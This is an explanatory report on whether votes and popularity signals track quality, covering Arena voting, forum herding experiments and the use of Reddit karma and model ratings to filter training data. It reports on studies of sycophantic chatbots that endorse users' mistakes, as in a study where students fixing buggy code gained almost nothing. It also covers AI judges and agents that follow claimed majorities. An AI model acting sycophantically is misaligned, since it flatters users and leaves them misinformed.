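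*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured an outcome more directly. The study gave 24 undergraduates two machine-learning programs, each containing four deliberate mistakes, and 10 to 15 minutes to improve each one. The students used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a franker chatbot for the other. The study measured how much of the gap they closed between the broken program's score and the score of a fully repaired version. On average, they closed 49% of the gap with the franker chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, and the 5% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

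The students nevertheless gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. Only seven of the 24 described a difference related to sycophancy, and some blamed their own questions for the worse results. But the students rated the franker chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and thought they had improved the program more with it. Asking people how the work went may therefore reveal more than asking whether they liked the assistant.

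With only 24 students, Bo and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate difference in the ratings. They also made the contrast between the chatbots unusually sharp by having a separate model, which had access to the solutions, identify each student's misunderstandings and pass them to both chatbots. The franker chatbot could then correct mistakes that an ordinary one might have missed, while the sycophantic one endorsed mistakes that had already been identified for it.

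### How much agreement people want

People often choose an agreeable assistant when they can compare several. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who did tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

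People like some kinds of sycophancy more than others. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates it into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People who found a chatbot obsequious tended to trust it less, and people who found it excited tended to trust it more. Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. If votes follow trust, they should discourage obsequiousness but do little to discourage uncritical agreement with a user's mistakes.

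*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the more pessimistic view. In the study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a list of 30, including estimating a tax bill, investing money and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before making their final decision, they talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning.

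Even so, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, compared with using no chatbot. It also brought people with opposing leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected it to push people further apart. The most likely explanation is that even slanted advice contained useful facts, and that users made some allowance for the slant. The more sycophantic chatbot, which supported the user's leaning with 77% of its considerations, neither brought people together nor drove them apart.

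Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot very slightly lower for usefulness and enjoyment, and were, if anything, less keen to use it again. Naveed and Fain likewise found that their agreeable versions got no better ratings than the default. Both results suggest that users' approval gives developers a reason to avoid bluntness, but little reason to make today's models more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024.

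These results are compatible with the harm that Bo and colleagues found, because a sycophantic chatbot can leave people better off than no chatbot but worse off than a franker one. The type of decision probably matters too. Few people take pride in a tax estimate, and Conlon and Schwardmann paid a bonus for accurate ones. Someone who has just fallen out with a sister has more to defend and gets no bonus for being accurate.

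### When votes are a good guide

Voters can recognize a real improvement in a model, even without seeing citations. Miroyan and colleagues entered two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the general Arena, one with web search and one without, and hid the citations. Across 544 votes the two versions did about equally well, and 45% of the votes were ties. But on requests for facts, voters preferred the version that could search. In Search Arena, the version without search lost to searching models more often than it won, again most clearly on requests for facts. Nobody checked which answers were correct, but a model that can look things up should get more facts right, so a test of accuracy would probably have favored the same models. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, and by a wider margin than they preferred the ordinary chatbot to the more sycophantic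 one.

Voters also seem less susceptible to padding when a question has a definite answer. In Search Arena, length had an effect of 0.33 across all votes, but only 0.16 on requests for facts. This may be because voters can more easily tell whether such a question has been answered, or because they prefer short answers to it.

However, only 19% of the prompts in Search Arena were requests for facts. For much of the rest, no outside standard is clearly better than the user's own opinion. An editor could judge whether a poem for a retirement party scans, but the person who asked for it knows the colleague and the office jokes. Users can also disagree about tone without either side being wrong, and an expert couldn't settle the matter for them. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, some students said a cheerful, agreeable chatbot made them suspicious, while others said it encouraged them to ask questions.

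Personal advice is the hardest case to judge because it often has no correct answer to check against, yet it can leave someone worse off. A vote cast at the end of the conversation reflects how the advice felt to the person, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this can be a poor guide to how the advice will affect them. A rating collected some weeks later would probably be more informative, even from the same person.

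Votes are therefore most likely to track quality when the answer can be checked, the voters know enough to check it, and the competing answers are written in similar styles. Style control can adjust for length and layout, but it can't correct for voters' failure to check the facts. The tenant's vote would have been much better evidence if both replies had been four lines long and linked to the law on deposits, and she had read it.

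## Experiments on visible popularity

Unlike Arena's voters, forum readers can nearly always see earlier votes, and forum scores later help to select training text. The score of 60 beside the tenant's post can affect the next reader's vote in two ways. She may take it as evidence that the advice is good, and she is also more likely to see the post, because many forums put high-scoring posts at the top of the page.

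Researchers measure the effects of visible popularity by randomly varying what people see. They usually judge quality by what people choose when they can't see other people's choices. The experiments therefore show how much seeing popularity changes people's choices, but not whether the people who chose without seeing it were right.

### Parallel music markets

A hit song may be unusually good or may have had a lucky start, and it is hard to tell which because it is released only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts addressed this by releasing the same songs several times in an experiment known as Music Lab, published in 2006 as *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

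The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of several separate "worlds". In the independent world, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In eight others, they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero. Since the songs were identical and the visitors were alike on average, large differences between the eight worlds had to come from early chance events that later visitors amplified.

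Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. The first version arranged the songs in a grid in random order. The second listed them in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the eight worlds where counts were visible. Both times, downloads were spread more unequally across songs in all eight of those worlds than in the independent one. Success was also less predictable: a song's share of downloads varied more from world to world than it did between random halves of the independent world. Both effects were stronger in the second version.

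Songs that did best in the independent world rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A very high count was therefore some evidence that people would have liked a song without seeing the counts, but the order of the songs in the middle showed little about how much people would have liked them. We can't attribute the larger effects in the second version to the counts alone, because that version also moved popular songs to where people would see them first.

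In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd astray*, Salganik and Watts reversed the counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not settle into the reversed order, and the best songs eventually recovered. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist van de Rijt argues that such recovery is normal. He reanalysed earlier experiments in which the displayed popularity had heavily favoured worse options, and found that the better options gained on the worse ones in every experiment. He also ran a new experiment long enough for the results to settle, and reports that the better option eventually won in every trial.

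This is reassuring for songs or posts that attract thousands of votes, but a forum comment may get only three votes before people stop reading it, which leaves little time for correction.

### One random vote

Like a hit song, a forum comment with a high score may owe its popularity to its quality or to the influence of earlier users. In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published an experiment on a news site that resembled Reddit, which they could not identify for legal reasons, according to MIT News. Over five months, the site randomly gave new comments an initial upvote, an initial downvote or no vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments. Readers viewed them more than ten million times and rated them 308,515 times (UPI, 2013).

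According to the abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*, an artificial upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average. An artificial downvote had no such lasting effect, because readers corrected it. The herding also depended on the topic and on whether readers were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies. With about three ratings per comment, the 25% gain probably came to less than one extra vote on average, but even this small distortion could easily decide whether a comment clears a low threshold.

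Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran the same kind of experiment on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, one program picked a new post every two minutes and another picked a new comment. Each program randomly upvoted the item, downvoted it or left it alone, after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later the program recorded the item's score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote.

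| Where the random vote went | Effect of an upvote on the final score | Effect of a downvote on the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed news site | +25% | Readers corrected it |
| Reddit posts | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit comments | No clear change in the average | −37% |

Upvoted posts were also 24.6% more likely than untouched ones to reach a score of 2,000. These averages depend heavily on a few very popular items, since at least half of the posts ended with a score of two or less. The three comment groups should have been about the same size, but the upvoted group contained 35,704 comments and the untouched group only 28,952, a gap far too large to be chance. If some comments dropped out of the data for reasons related to their votes, the 37% figure could be misleading. The three groups of posts were almost equal in size.

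The effect of downvotes probably differed between the two sites because they sorted their pages differently. According to Glenski and Weninger, the unnamed site ordered comments only by time, so an unfairly downvoted comment stayed where readers could see it and upvote it. Reddit uses votes to order the page and by default shows only the top 200 comments. In a long thread, a single early downvote may have hidden a comment from readers who would have upvoted it.

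### Position, length and too many answers

The experiment in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) was designed to separate the effect of an answer's score from the effect of its position. About 500 paid participants chose the best answers to ten questions from a forum for learners of English. Each question came with two or eight real answers. Some participants saw the answers in random order without scores. Others saw them sorted by randomly generated scores, but were told that the scores showed how many people had chosen each answer before.

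Among people who saw eight answers with scores, 68% of choices came from the top half of the list, although the order was meaningless. With two answers, 58% of choices went to the top one. Once the researchers allowed for position, a higher score made no detectable difference. People seem to have used the scores mainly as a reason to trust the top of the list, and they moved their mouse over the lower answers slightly less often. Because the highest score always came first, the experiment couldn't fully separate the effect of score from that of position, but early results from a version that did separate them suggested the same.

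Rating one comment is a different task from picking the best of eight answers, which may explain why this result differs from the one on the unnamed news site, where a vote had an effect without changing a comment's place. Someone who has to compare eight answers may rely on their order in the list to avoid reading them all.

In August 2009, Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, switched from listing answers with equal scores from oldest to newest to listing them in random order. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman looked at real votes on pairs of tied answers on Stack Overflow, the network's site for programmers. The older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the next vote when it was always listed first than when the order was random. Because the scores were equal, the count can't explain the difference.

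Position also seems to matter more when a question has more answers. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analysed 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. Their statistical model used a dozen features, including the author's reputation, the number of links and the answer's readability, to predict which answer would get the next vote. The two best predictors were an answer's place on the page and its share of the total words in all answers to the question. As the number of answers grew from two to 20, both predictors became more important and votes became easier to predict.

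The total number of words had a slightly negative effect, which suggests that voters chose answers with a large share of the words because those answers took up more of the screen than their rivals, rather than because they were long or thorough. Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker accepted it than before.

These are correlations, and an answer's place on the page partly reflects its quality, since earlier voters put it there. People who vote late, when there are many answers, may also be less careful than early voters. The experiment with random scores and the change in the order of tied answers are stronger evidence that a high position itself attracts votes. The studies suggest that a high score is the weakest sign of quality on questions with many answers, which tend to be the popular ones.

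### When popularity helps readers

Sorting by popularity can still be useful, because nobody can read everything. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, used a simple model to work out when it helps. Each item has a fixed quality between 0 and 1, which determines how often people would choose it if they couldn't see its popularity. People then choose items one at a time. With probability β, a person chooses by popularity, and the chance of choosing the item ranked r is proportional to

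1 / r^α

Otherwise, the person chooses by quality, and an item of quality 0.8 is twice as likely to be chosen as one of quality 0.4. The exponent α represents how hard it is to explore beyond the top of the list. At α = 1, the first item is ten times as likely to be chosen as the tenth, and at α = 3 it is a thousand times as likely.

If everyone chooses by quality, the average quality of the chosen items is about two-thirds, because people still pick many mediocre ones. It falls to a half, the same as picking at random, if everyone chooses by popularity. A mixture of the two can give a higher average than either alone. In simulations of a million choices, average quality was highest at α = 1 with about 40% of choices based on popularity, because people who chose by quality moved good items up the ranking, where those who chose by popularity then found them.

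When α was 2, the ranking tended to settle before the quality-based choices had corrected for luck in the first few choices. When α was close to zero, popularity-based choices were spread almost evenly across items and only diluted the quality-based ones. Popularity always made the full ranking a less accurate guide to quality, even when it improved what the average person ended up with. This tradeoff can be acceptable for a site meant to help its readers, but someone who later uses the scores to judge individual items gets the less accurate ranking without that benefit.

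At the model's best point, 60% of people ignore popularity altogether and can compare every item, which is a generous assumption. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that people can recognize the best item only within a small random selection. It also finds both a harmful and a benign regime. In the benign regime, a little effort by users to tell good items from bad is enough to bring popularity fully into line with quality.

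### Popularity labels on AI output, and AI judges

Few experiments attach vote counts to AI-written answers and measure how people's ratings change. The closest parallel, *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021), adapted the Music Lab experiment to AI-generated images of hybrid animals and randomly varied whether people knew what others had chosen. People probably follow earlier votes on chatbot answers much as they do on forum comments, but the size of the effect is unknown.

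There is more evidence on whether AI judges follow a crowd. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave judges 439 questions with two answers each, one labelled as better in an existing dataset. They added a sentence claiming that a majority of people, from 60% to 90%, believed the worse answer was better. A judge may change its verdict when it is given the same prompt again, so they subtracted those chance changes.

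| Judge | Verdicts changed by the claimed majority, per 100, beyond chance |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 |
| Perplexity Decider | 26 |
| Clef | 27 |

The last two are typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Both are built on Qwen3.8-27B, yet the claimed majority swayed them more than four times as often as it swayed that model. Lukassen and colleagues counted a judge as biased only if they could be confident that the claimed majority changed more than five in 100 of its verdicts. By that rule, the claimed majority biased five of the eight typed decision models and none of the five language models from 2026. Typed decision models attract developers because the 2026 language models cost 37 times as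 much to use as judges.

The claimed majority was invented and always backed the worse answer. If 90% of people really had preferred an answer, and had judged independently, an uncertain judge would have some reason to lean towards it. Across most of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tested, typed decision models mainly changed verdicts in which they had low confidence. The claimed majority also often moved their probabilities by more than ten percentage points without changing the verdict, which would matter if a developer used those probabilities as rewards in training.

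Other recent studies have shown models their peers' answers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that models sometimes go along with a group to fit in, not only because they treat its opinion as evidence, though how strongly they do so varies greatly between models. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues review work by Qu and colleagues, who found that peers who agree on a wrong answer hurt performance more than peers who agree on a right answer improve it. They also cite a comparison of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo, in which methods that made models resist mistaken peers generally made them less likely to learn from correct ones.

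Hashemi and colleagues also repeated Music Lab with 13 models and 168,480 simulated visitors. Each visitor had an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. It saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each model had one independent world and 16 in which visitors could see earlier recommendations. In eight of those 16, the most recommended songs also appeared first.

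All 13 models herded. By a standard statistical measure, when songs were in random order, visible counts shifted the distribution of the models' recommendations away from the independent world about nine times as far as they had shifted the choices of Music Lab's human visitors. When songs were sorted by popularity, the shift was about four times as large as the human one. In the sorted worlds, the first 30 visitors' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the independent world did, for every model. Models that reason before they answer herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level in the sorted worlds.

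The human markets also corrected themselves more reliably than the model markets. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half than in the first. With the models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change in the sorted worlds was about zero.

The comparison with people is rough, since the human visitors heard music and downloaded it, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. All the simulated visitors to a given world were also the same model with different personal details, so they shared its tendencies. A title such as "Velvet Web" gives a model little information for choosing what to read, so the count is unusually useful. When Hashemi and colleagues let visitors read 12 songs instead of four, herding fell but didn't disappear. This may help explain why the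 results look so much worse than those of Lukassen and colleagues, whose judges could read both answers in full. A small bias can also grow when each choice changes what the next visitor sees.

However, models don't always herd. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to simulate the readers in a first-vote experiment. The simulated readers upvoted the comment regardless of its first vote, and the final scores in the three conditions were 12, 13 and 11. Readers who approve of everything can't be swayed by earlier votes, but their scores don't help distinguish good comments from bad ones.

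### What blind voting removes

Hiding votes until people have judged removes the vote count, the order based on it, and labels such as Stack Exchange's mark for an accepted answer. Arena voters lose very little when votes are hidden, because they have only two answers to read and don't need a ranking to find them. Having only two answers also helps because voters on Stack Exchange relied least on position when there were few answers.

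Some preference for position remains. In the experiment on English questions, people who saw two answers without scores chose the second more often than the first, and Arena found that some of its voters favoured the answer on the left. If a site assigns positions at random, the preference only adds noise. For example, if one voter in ten always picks the left-hand answer and a model wins 60% of the other votes, it ends up with 59% overall. Random positions don't reduce the appeal of longer answers or prevent voters from recognizing a model by its style.

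A busy forum can't hide popularity so easily, because readers need some way to find the good posts. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman suggest that a site could first show answers in random order without scores, then sort them once it has enough votes. In their experiment, once they averaged over position, the same answers tended to be popular whether people saw two answers or eight. Early readers would see more bad answers, but the scores would be much closer to blind votes. Hiding popularity from an AI judge takes almost no effort, since a developer can delete the vote counts before the judge reads the text.

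## Popularity scores in the making of training datasets

When developers select training text by forum votes, herding and page position also affect what they select. Developers have used popularity to choose web pages, find examples of good writing, build pairs of better and worse answers, and pick out attractive images. Quality here mostly means how well a model does on tests after training on the selected text.

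### Pages linked from Reddit

OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's score based on upvotes. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues explain that they chose this method because general web archives contained too much unintelligible text and filtering them by hand would have cost too much. They took the karma score as a sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

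The rule produced 45 million links. After removing duplicates and cleaning the text, OpenAI had a dataset of slightly more than eight million documents, or 40 gigabytes, and named it WebText. OpenAI left out Wikipedia, because many tests draw on it, and all links posted after December 2017. The cleaning also removed non-English pages, using rules that OpenAI did not disclose, according to *WebText Background*, part of the documentation for OpenWebText2, a public dataset that follows the same recipe.

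A Reddit post starts with a score of 1, so 3 karma means only two more upvotes than downvotes. That threshold would still exclude many posts, since at least half of those in Glenski and Weninger's experiment ended with a score of two or less. But a single vote could decide whether a page was included. A page with 3 karma counted as much as one with 30,000, so WebText was not a collection of viral posts. Some voters may have read only the post's title, not the page itself.

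GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight language-modelling tests without training on any of them. But Radford and colleagues don't compare it with a matching model trained on unfiltered pages, so its success doesn't show how much the karma rule contributed.

### Popular answers as examples of good writing

Reddit links can't supply the trillions of words that newer models need. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used popularity less directly. It trained a classifier, a small program that scores each page on how closely it resembles a set of good examples. Half of the classifier's roughly 400,000 training documents were random web pages. The other half, the good examples, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of AI-written instructions and answers, and from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For each ELI5 question, the paper used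 the answer with the most karma.

The classifier uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words, which makes it fast enough to score an enormous web archive. Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of documents, about 3.8 trillion tokens, so a few hundred thousand examples helped select trillions of words that no Reddit user had voted on.

To compare filters, they trained models of the same size in the same way on the text that each filter kept. They scored the models on 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy. These are the results for models with about 7 billion parameters:

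| Examples of good text | Share of documents kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 |

OpenWebText2 uses the same 3-karma rule as WebText, and it came last, so Reddit users' approval alone can't explain why the ELI5 mixture did so well. Popularity measured by links did even worse. In tests with smaller models, Li and colleagues kept the pages that other pages were most likely to link to, which lowered the score from 27.5 to 26.1, while the classifier trained on OpenHermes and ELI5 raised it to 30.2.

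None of these comparisons isolates the effect of votes, because every run that used ELI5 also used OpenHermes. A direct test would compare the top answer to each ELI5 question with an ignored answer from the same thread. The format of the examples may matter more than their karma. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the examples are mostly instructions and questions with answers, not encyclopedia or book prose. Many of the tests are also made up of questions, so a filter that favours question-and-answer text would probably raise scores even if nobody had voted.

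The classifier might also have let in test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, found that this classifier ranks leaked test questions so highly that keeping the top 5% of documents would make them about 20 times as common. By the same arithmetic, keeping the top 10% would make them up to ten times as common. However, when Li and colleagues removed suspected copies of two major tests' questions from the training data and retrained, the scores rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and from 77.9% to 78.4% on the other. Leaked questions therefore probably don't explain the gains on those two tests.

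*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that such classifiers help largely by removing pages that resemble typical bad ones. In its experiments, training on filtered web text sometimes gave better results than training on the good examples themselves, even when there were plenty of them. If the benefit came from imitating the good examples, training on them directly should have worked at least as well. A popular ELI5 answer may therefore be a useful example simply because it doesn't look like spam, even if it isn't the best answer in its thread.

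### From votes to model ratings

The main alternative to votes is to have a language model rate the text, and in 2024 this wasn't clearly better. Li and colleagues selected documents by asking a model whether each one was helpful, and this method scored 28.6 in the small-scale tests, compared with 30.2 for the forum-based classifier. They also trained a model on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset filtered by a classifier that imitates a language model's ratings of educational value. That model scored 41.9, while one trained for the same amount on their own dataset scored 48.9, although the two datasets differ in more than the classifier.

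The two classifiers choose very different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) found that, of the documents at least one classifier rated highly, both rated only 10% highly. The forum-based classifier alone favored 54%, and the educational one alone favored 35%. Combining them yielded more usable text, and results on nine tests were as good as or slightly better than with either alone. *GneissWeb* (2025) also uses the forum-based classifier alongside one trained partly on a language model's ratings.

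Developers were still using popular ELI5 answers to train quality classifiers at the end of 2025. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that the model's quality classifier was trained on OpenHermes, ELI5 and two collections of chatbot conversations. The classifier sorted the web text that made up about three-quarters of the model's pre-training data. The developers also mention the number of copies of a page on the web as a rough sign of quality, but they gave up this signal when they removed duplicates. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) also compared a classifier trained on OpenHermes and ELI5 with one whose good examples came from the highest-scoring part of its own data.

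Some builders in 2026 rely on ratings from language models instead. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German model whose developers had a language model rate the educational value of a sample of pages, then used those ratings to train a program that needs less compute to rate the rest. The company Reflection used a similar method for its open-weight model Beam. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the resulting classifier with the forum-based one from DataComp-LM. On a small set of documents the team had labelled good or bad by hand, Reflection's classifier scored a good document above a bad one 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the forum-based classifier and 52% for FineWeb-Edu's, which is barely better than chance.

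Reflection chose those documents partly to expose mistakes, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary pages. In a more convincing test, Reflection trained models of several sizes on text ranked by each classifier. Models trained with the forum-based ranking needed on average 35% more computation to predict held-out web text equally well. Reflection chose the held-out text, but the result is still good evidence that a language model's ratings can now select training text better than resemblance to popular answers can.

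Reflection still uses popularity in one case, when identical code files appear in several projects. It keeps the copy from the project with more stars and forks, which are signs of programmers' interest. Since the copies are identical, this determines which project the file comes from but not what it contains.

Ratings by a model have weaknesses similar to those of votes. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewording a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its educational score enough to get it into the training data. If the tenant's warm reply were reworded as an encyclopedia entry, it might pass such a filter with the wrong deadline still in it.

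It is hard to know how common either method is at the largest companies. Li and colleagues complain that the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma let people download the models but describe their training data only in general terms, if at all. Even Reflection, which explains its filters at length, describes the judge behind its quality classifier only as a strong language model with a handwritten prompt. The public record therefore shows a move from votes to model ratings only among developers who publish their methods, who may not be typical.

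### Pairs of forum answers

In post-training, forum scores can replace the comparisons by paid raters that are usually used to train a reward model. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, last updated in 2023, contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments. The two comments in each pair reply to the same post, and a label marks the one that users preferred. The pairs come from 18 forums on subjects from baking to philosophy, with 23,287 from a legal advice forum.

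Older comments have had more time to collect votes, so a higher score may only mean that a comment came first. Kawin Ethayarajh and the dataset's other creators therefore kept a pair only if the comment with the higher score was posted no earlier than the other. The later comment had less time to collect votes and still won. (One line in the dataset's description states this rule backwards, but the introduction and the data fields give it correctly.)

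One of the pairs comes from a cooking forum, where somebody with ten pounds of raspberries wanted to separate them into individual seeds and was tired of using tweezers. One comment suggested Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down plant tissue. The other said that raspberry stains fade, which was no help with the seeds. DagsHub, a site that hosts a copy of the dataset, gives the times and scores:

| Comment | Posted | Score |
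|---|---|---|
| Raspberry stains fade | First | 166 |
| Use an enzyme | 2 seconds later | 340 |

The enzyme comment was posted later and scored higher, so the pair goes into the dataset with that comment as the winner. If the comment about stains had scored 340 and the other 166, the creators would have discarded the pair, even though a two-second head start could hardly have affected the scores. The enzyme comment was also clearly the more useful answer.

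The time rule removes the advantage of being posted first, but a comment can still benefit from an early lead in votes. Suppose the enzyme comment got two quick upvotes and moved above the other comment. More readers would then have seen it, along with its higher score. In Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's experiment on an unnamed news site, a single early upvote raised final scores by 25% on average. An effect of that size can't account for the result, because removing a 25% boost from 340 leaves 272, still far more than 166. But nobody knows how many votes the comment got because of its position on the page. Many other pairs are closer, and herding could more easily have decided those.

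Stanford acknowledges this problem and says that people might have voted differently if they had not seen the scores. It suggests training only on pairs in which one comment has at least twice the other's score, as the enzyme comment does. On the cooking forum, a model trained this way, with at most five pairs from each post, was better at predicting most of the other pairs. That shows the labels had become more consistent, but herding could also make them consistent if readers regularly favour the same kinds of early leader.

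The rule also means that the first comment in a thread never wins a pair unless another arrived in the same second, because the winner can't be the earlier comment. If the first comment is a short, correct answer posted within a minute, it will appear in the dataset only as a loser, if at all. A reward model might learn from this to favour the longer answers that people write later.

The choice of threads adds to the influence of popularity. The creators started from each forum's 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time and searched for similar ones. To be included, a post needed a score of at least 10 and each comment a score of at least 2, so a good comment whose score stayed low after an early downvote is missing. The creators warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and Western.

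Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* extends the collection to Stack Exchange and has more than a million pairs. A rule based on posting time can't remove the distortions that Burghardt and colleagues found in Stack Exchange votes, because a later answer can also be long, well placed or marked as accepted.

Arena's released votes avoid most of these problems because they are blind. But each comparison usually has only one vote, while the scores in the raspberry pair required at least 504 upvotes. The answers also come from models, so the votes can teach a reward model which chatbot reply people like, but little about how a good human expert would have answered. According to Stanford, Anthropic has said that it collected preferences from Reddit by a different method. Anthropic did not release them.

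### Images chosen by ratings

The best-documented filter for images is based on ratings from a fairly narrow group of people. LAION, a non-profit, collected 5.86 billion images with captions from the web. Its founder, Christoph Schuhmann, then trained a program to predict how people would rate an image from 1 to 10. About 1.2 billion images with English captions had a predicted rating of at least 4.5. Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on images selected this way. A stricter threshold of 6.5, popular with researchers, leaves about 625,000 images, or one in 1,900 of those 1.2 billion.

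Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings to three sources:

| Source of ratings | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online photography contests, 2002–2012 | 255,530 | 210.1 | Members of an English-language contest site |
| AI-generated images | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| Images containing logos and text | 26,730 | 1.48 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

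Most of the images in the last two groups had a rating from just one person, and the 50 most active raters supplied 87% of the ratings of AI-generated images. The contest scores drew on more votes, but they measured how good a photograph was for a particular theme. Contests on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to produce lower scores. Unconventional photographs tended to divide the voters, but Schuhmann trained the program on average scores, which hide such disagreement. He also chose the program's design and the mix of data partly by looking at the results and following his own taste.

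Taylor and colleagues then ran the program on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored at least 6.5, most of them oil paintings and Japanese woodblock prints. In a second collection, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted street scenes, scored at least 6.5, but only one of 762 by Picasso did.

They interpret the results as a bias towards Western and Japanese art. None of the 6,191 works in the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania scored 6 or higher, whereas about 82 would have done so at the museum's average rate. The medium may explain part of this, because the program seems to give low scores to photographs of objects wherever the objects come from. Only 12 of the 37,709 works in the department for European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6, and at that rate one would expect just two from the Africa, ancient Americas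 and Oceania department. Whatever the reason, the images selected for training would include very little African carving and a great many landscapes.

The filter also changes which people appear in the dataset. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to pass the 6.5 threshold, and those whose captions mentioned men or gay people were less likely. Among the images that passed, 15,706 had captions containing "woman" or "women", and 102 had captions containing "gay" or "gays". Captions leave out a lot, so these counts measure what the captions mention more accurately than who appears in the images.

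It is unclear how much this filter influences current image generators. Stability AI said only that it trained its 2024 model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on a wide variety of data, including "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data", and did not name the filter.

### Whose writing gets through

Text filters can also favour some groups of writers over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues reconstructed GPT-3's quality filter and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban ZIP codes. Its scores did not correspond to factual reliability or literary acclaim.

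The GPT-3 filter's good examples came from Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit, so Reddit votes don't explain all of its scores. Schools with more money may also produce more carefully edited newspapers, and a teacher might agree with some of the scores. But a model also has to handle less formal student writing, and the filter leaves less of it in the training data.

*AboutMe* (2024) studied the same question using pages where website owners describe themselves, which often mention their work, interests and location. It found that some quality filters largely filter by topic. A page about a hobby or trade that the good examples seldom mention can get a low score even if it is well written.

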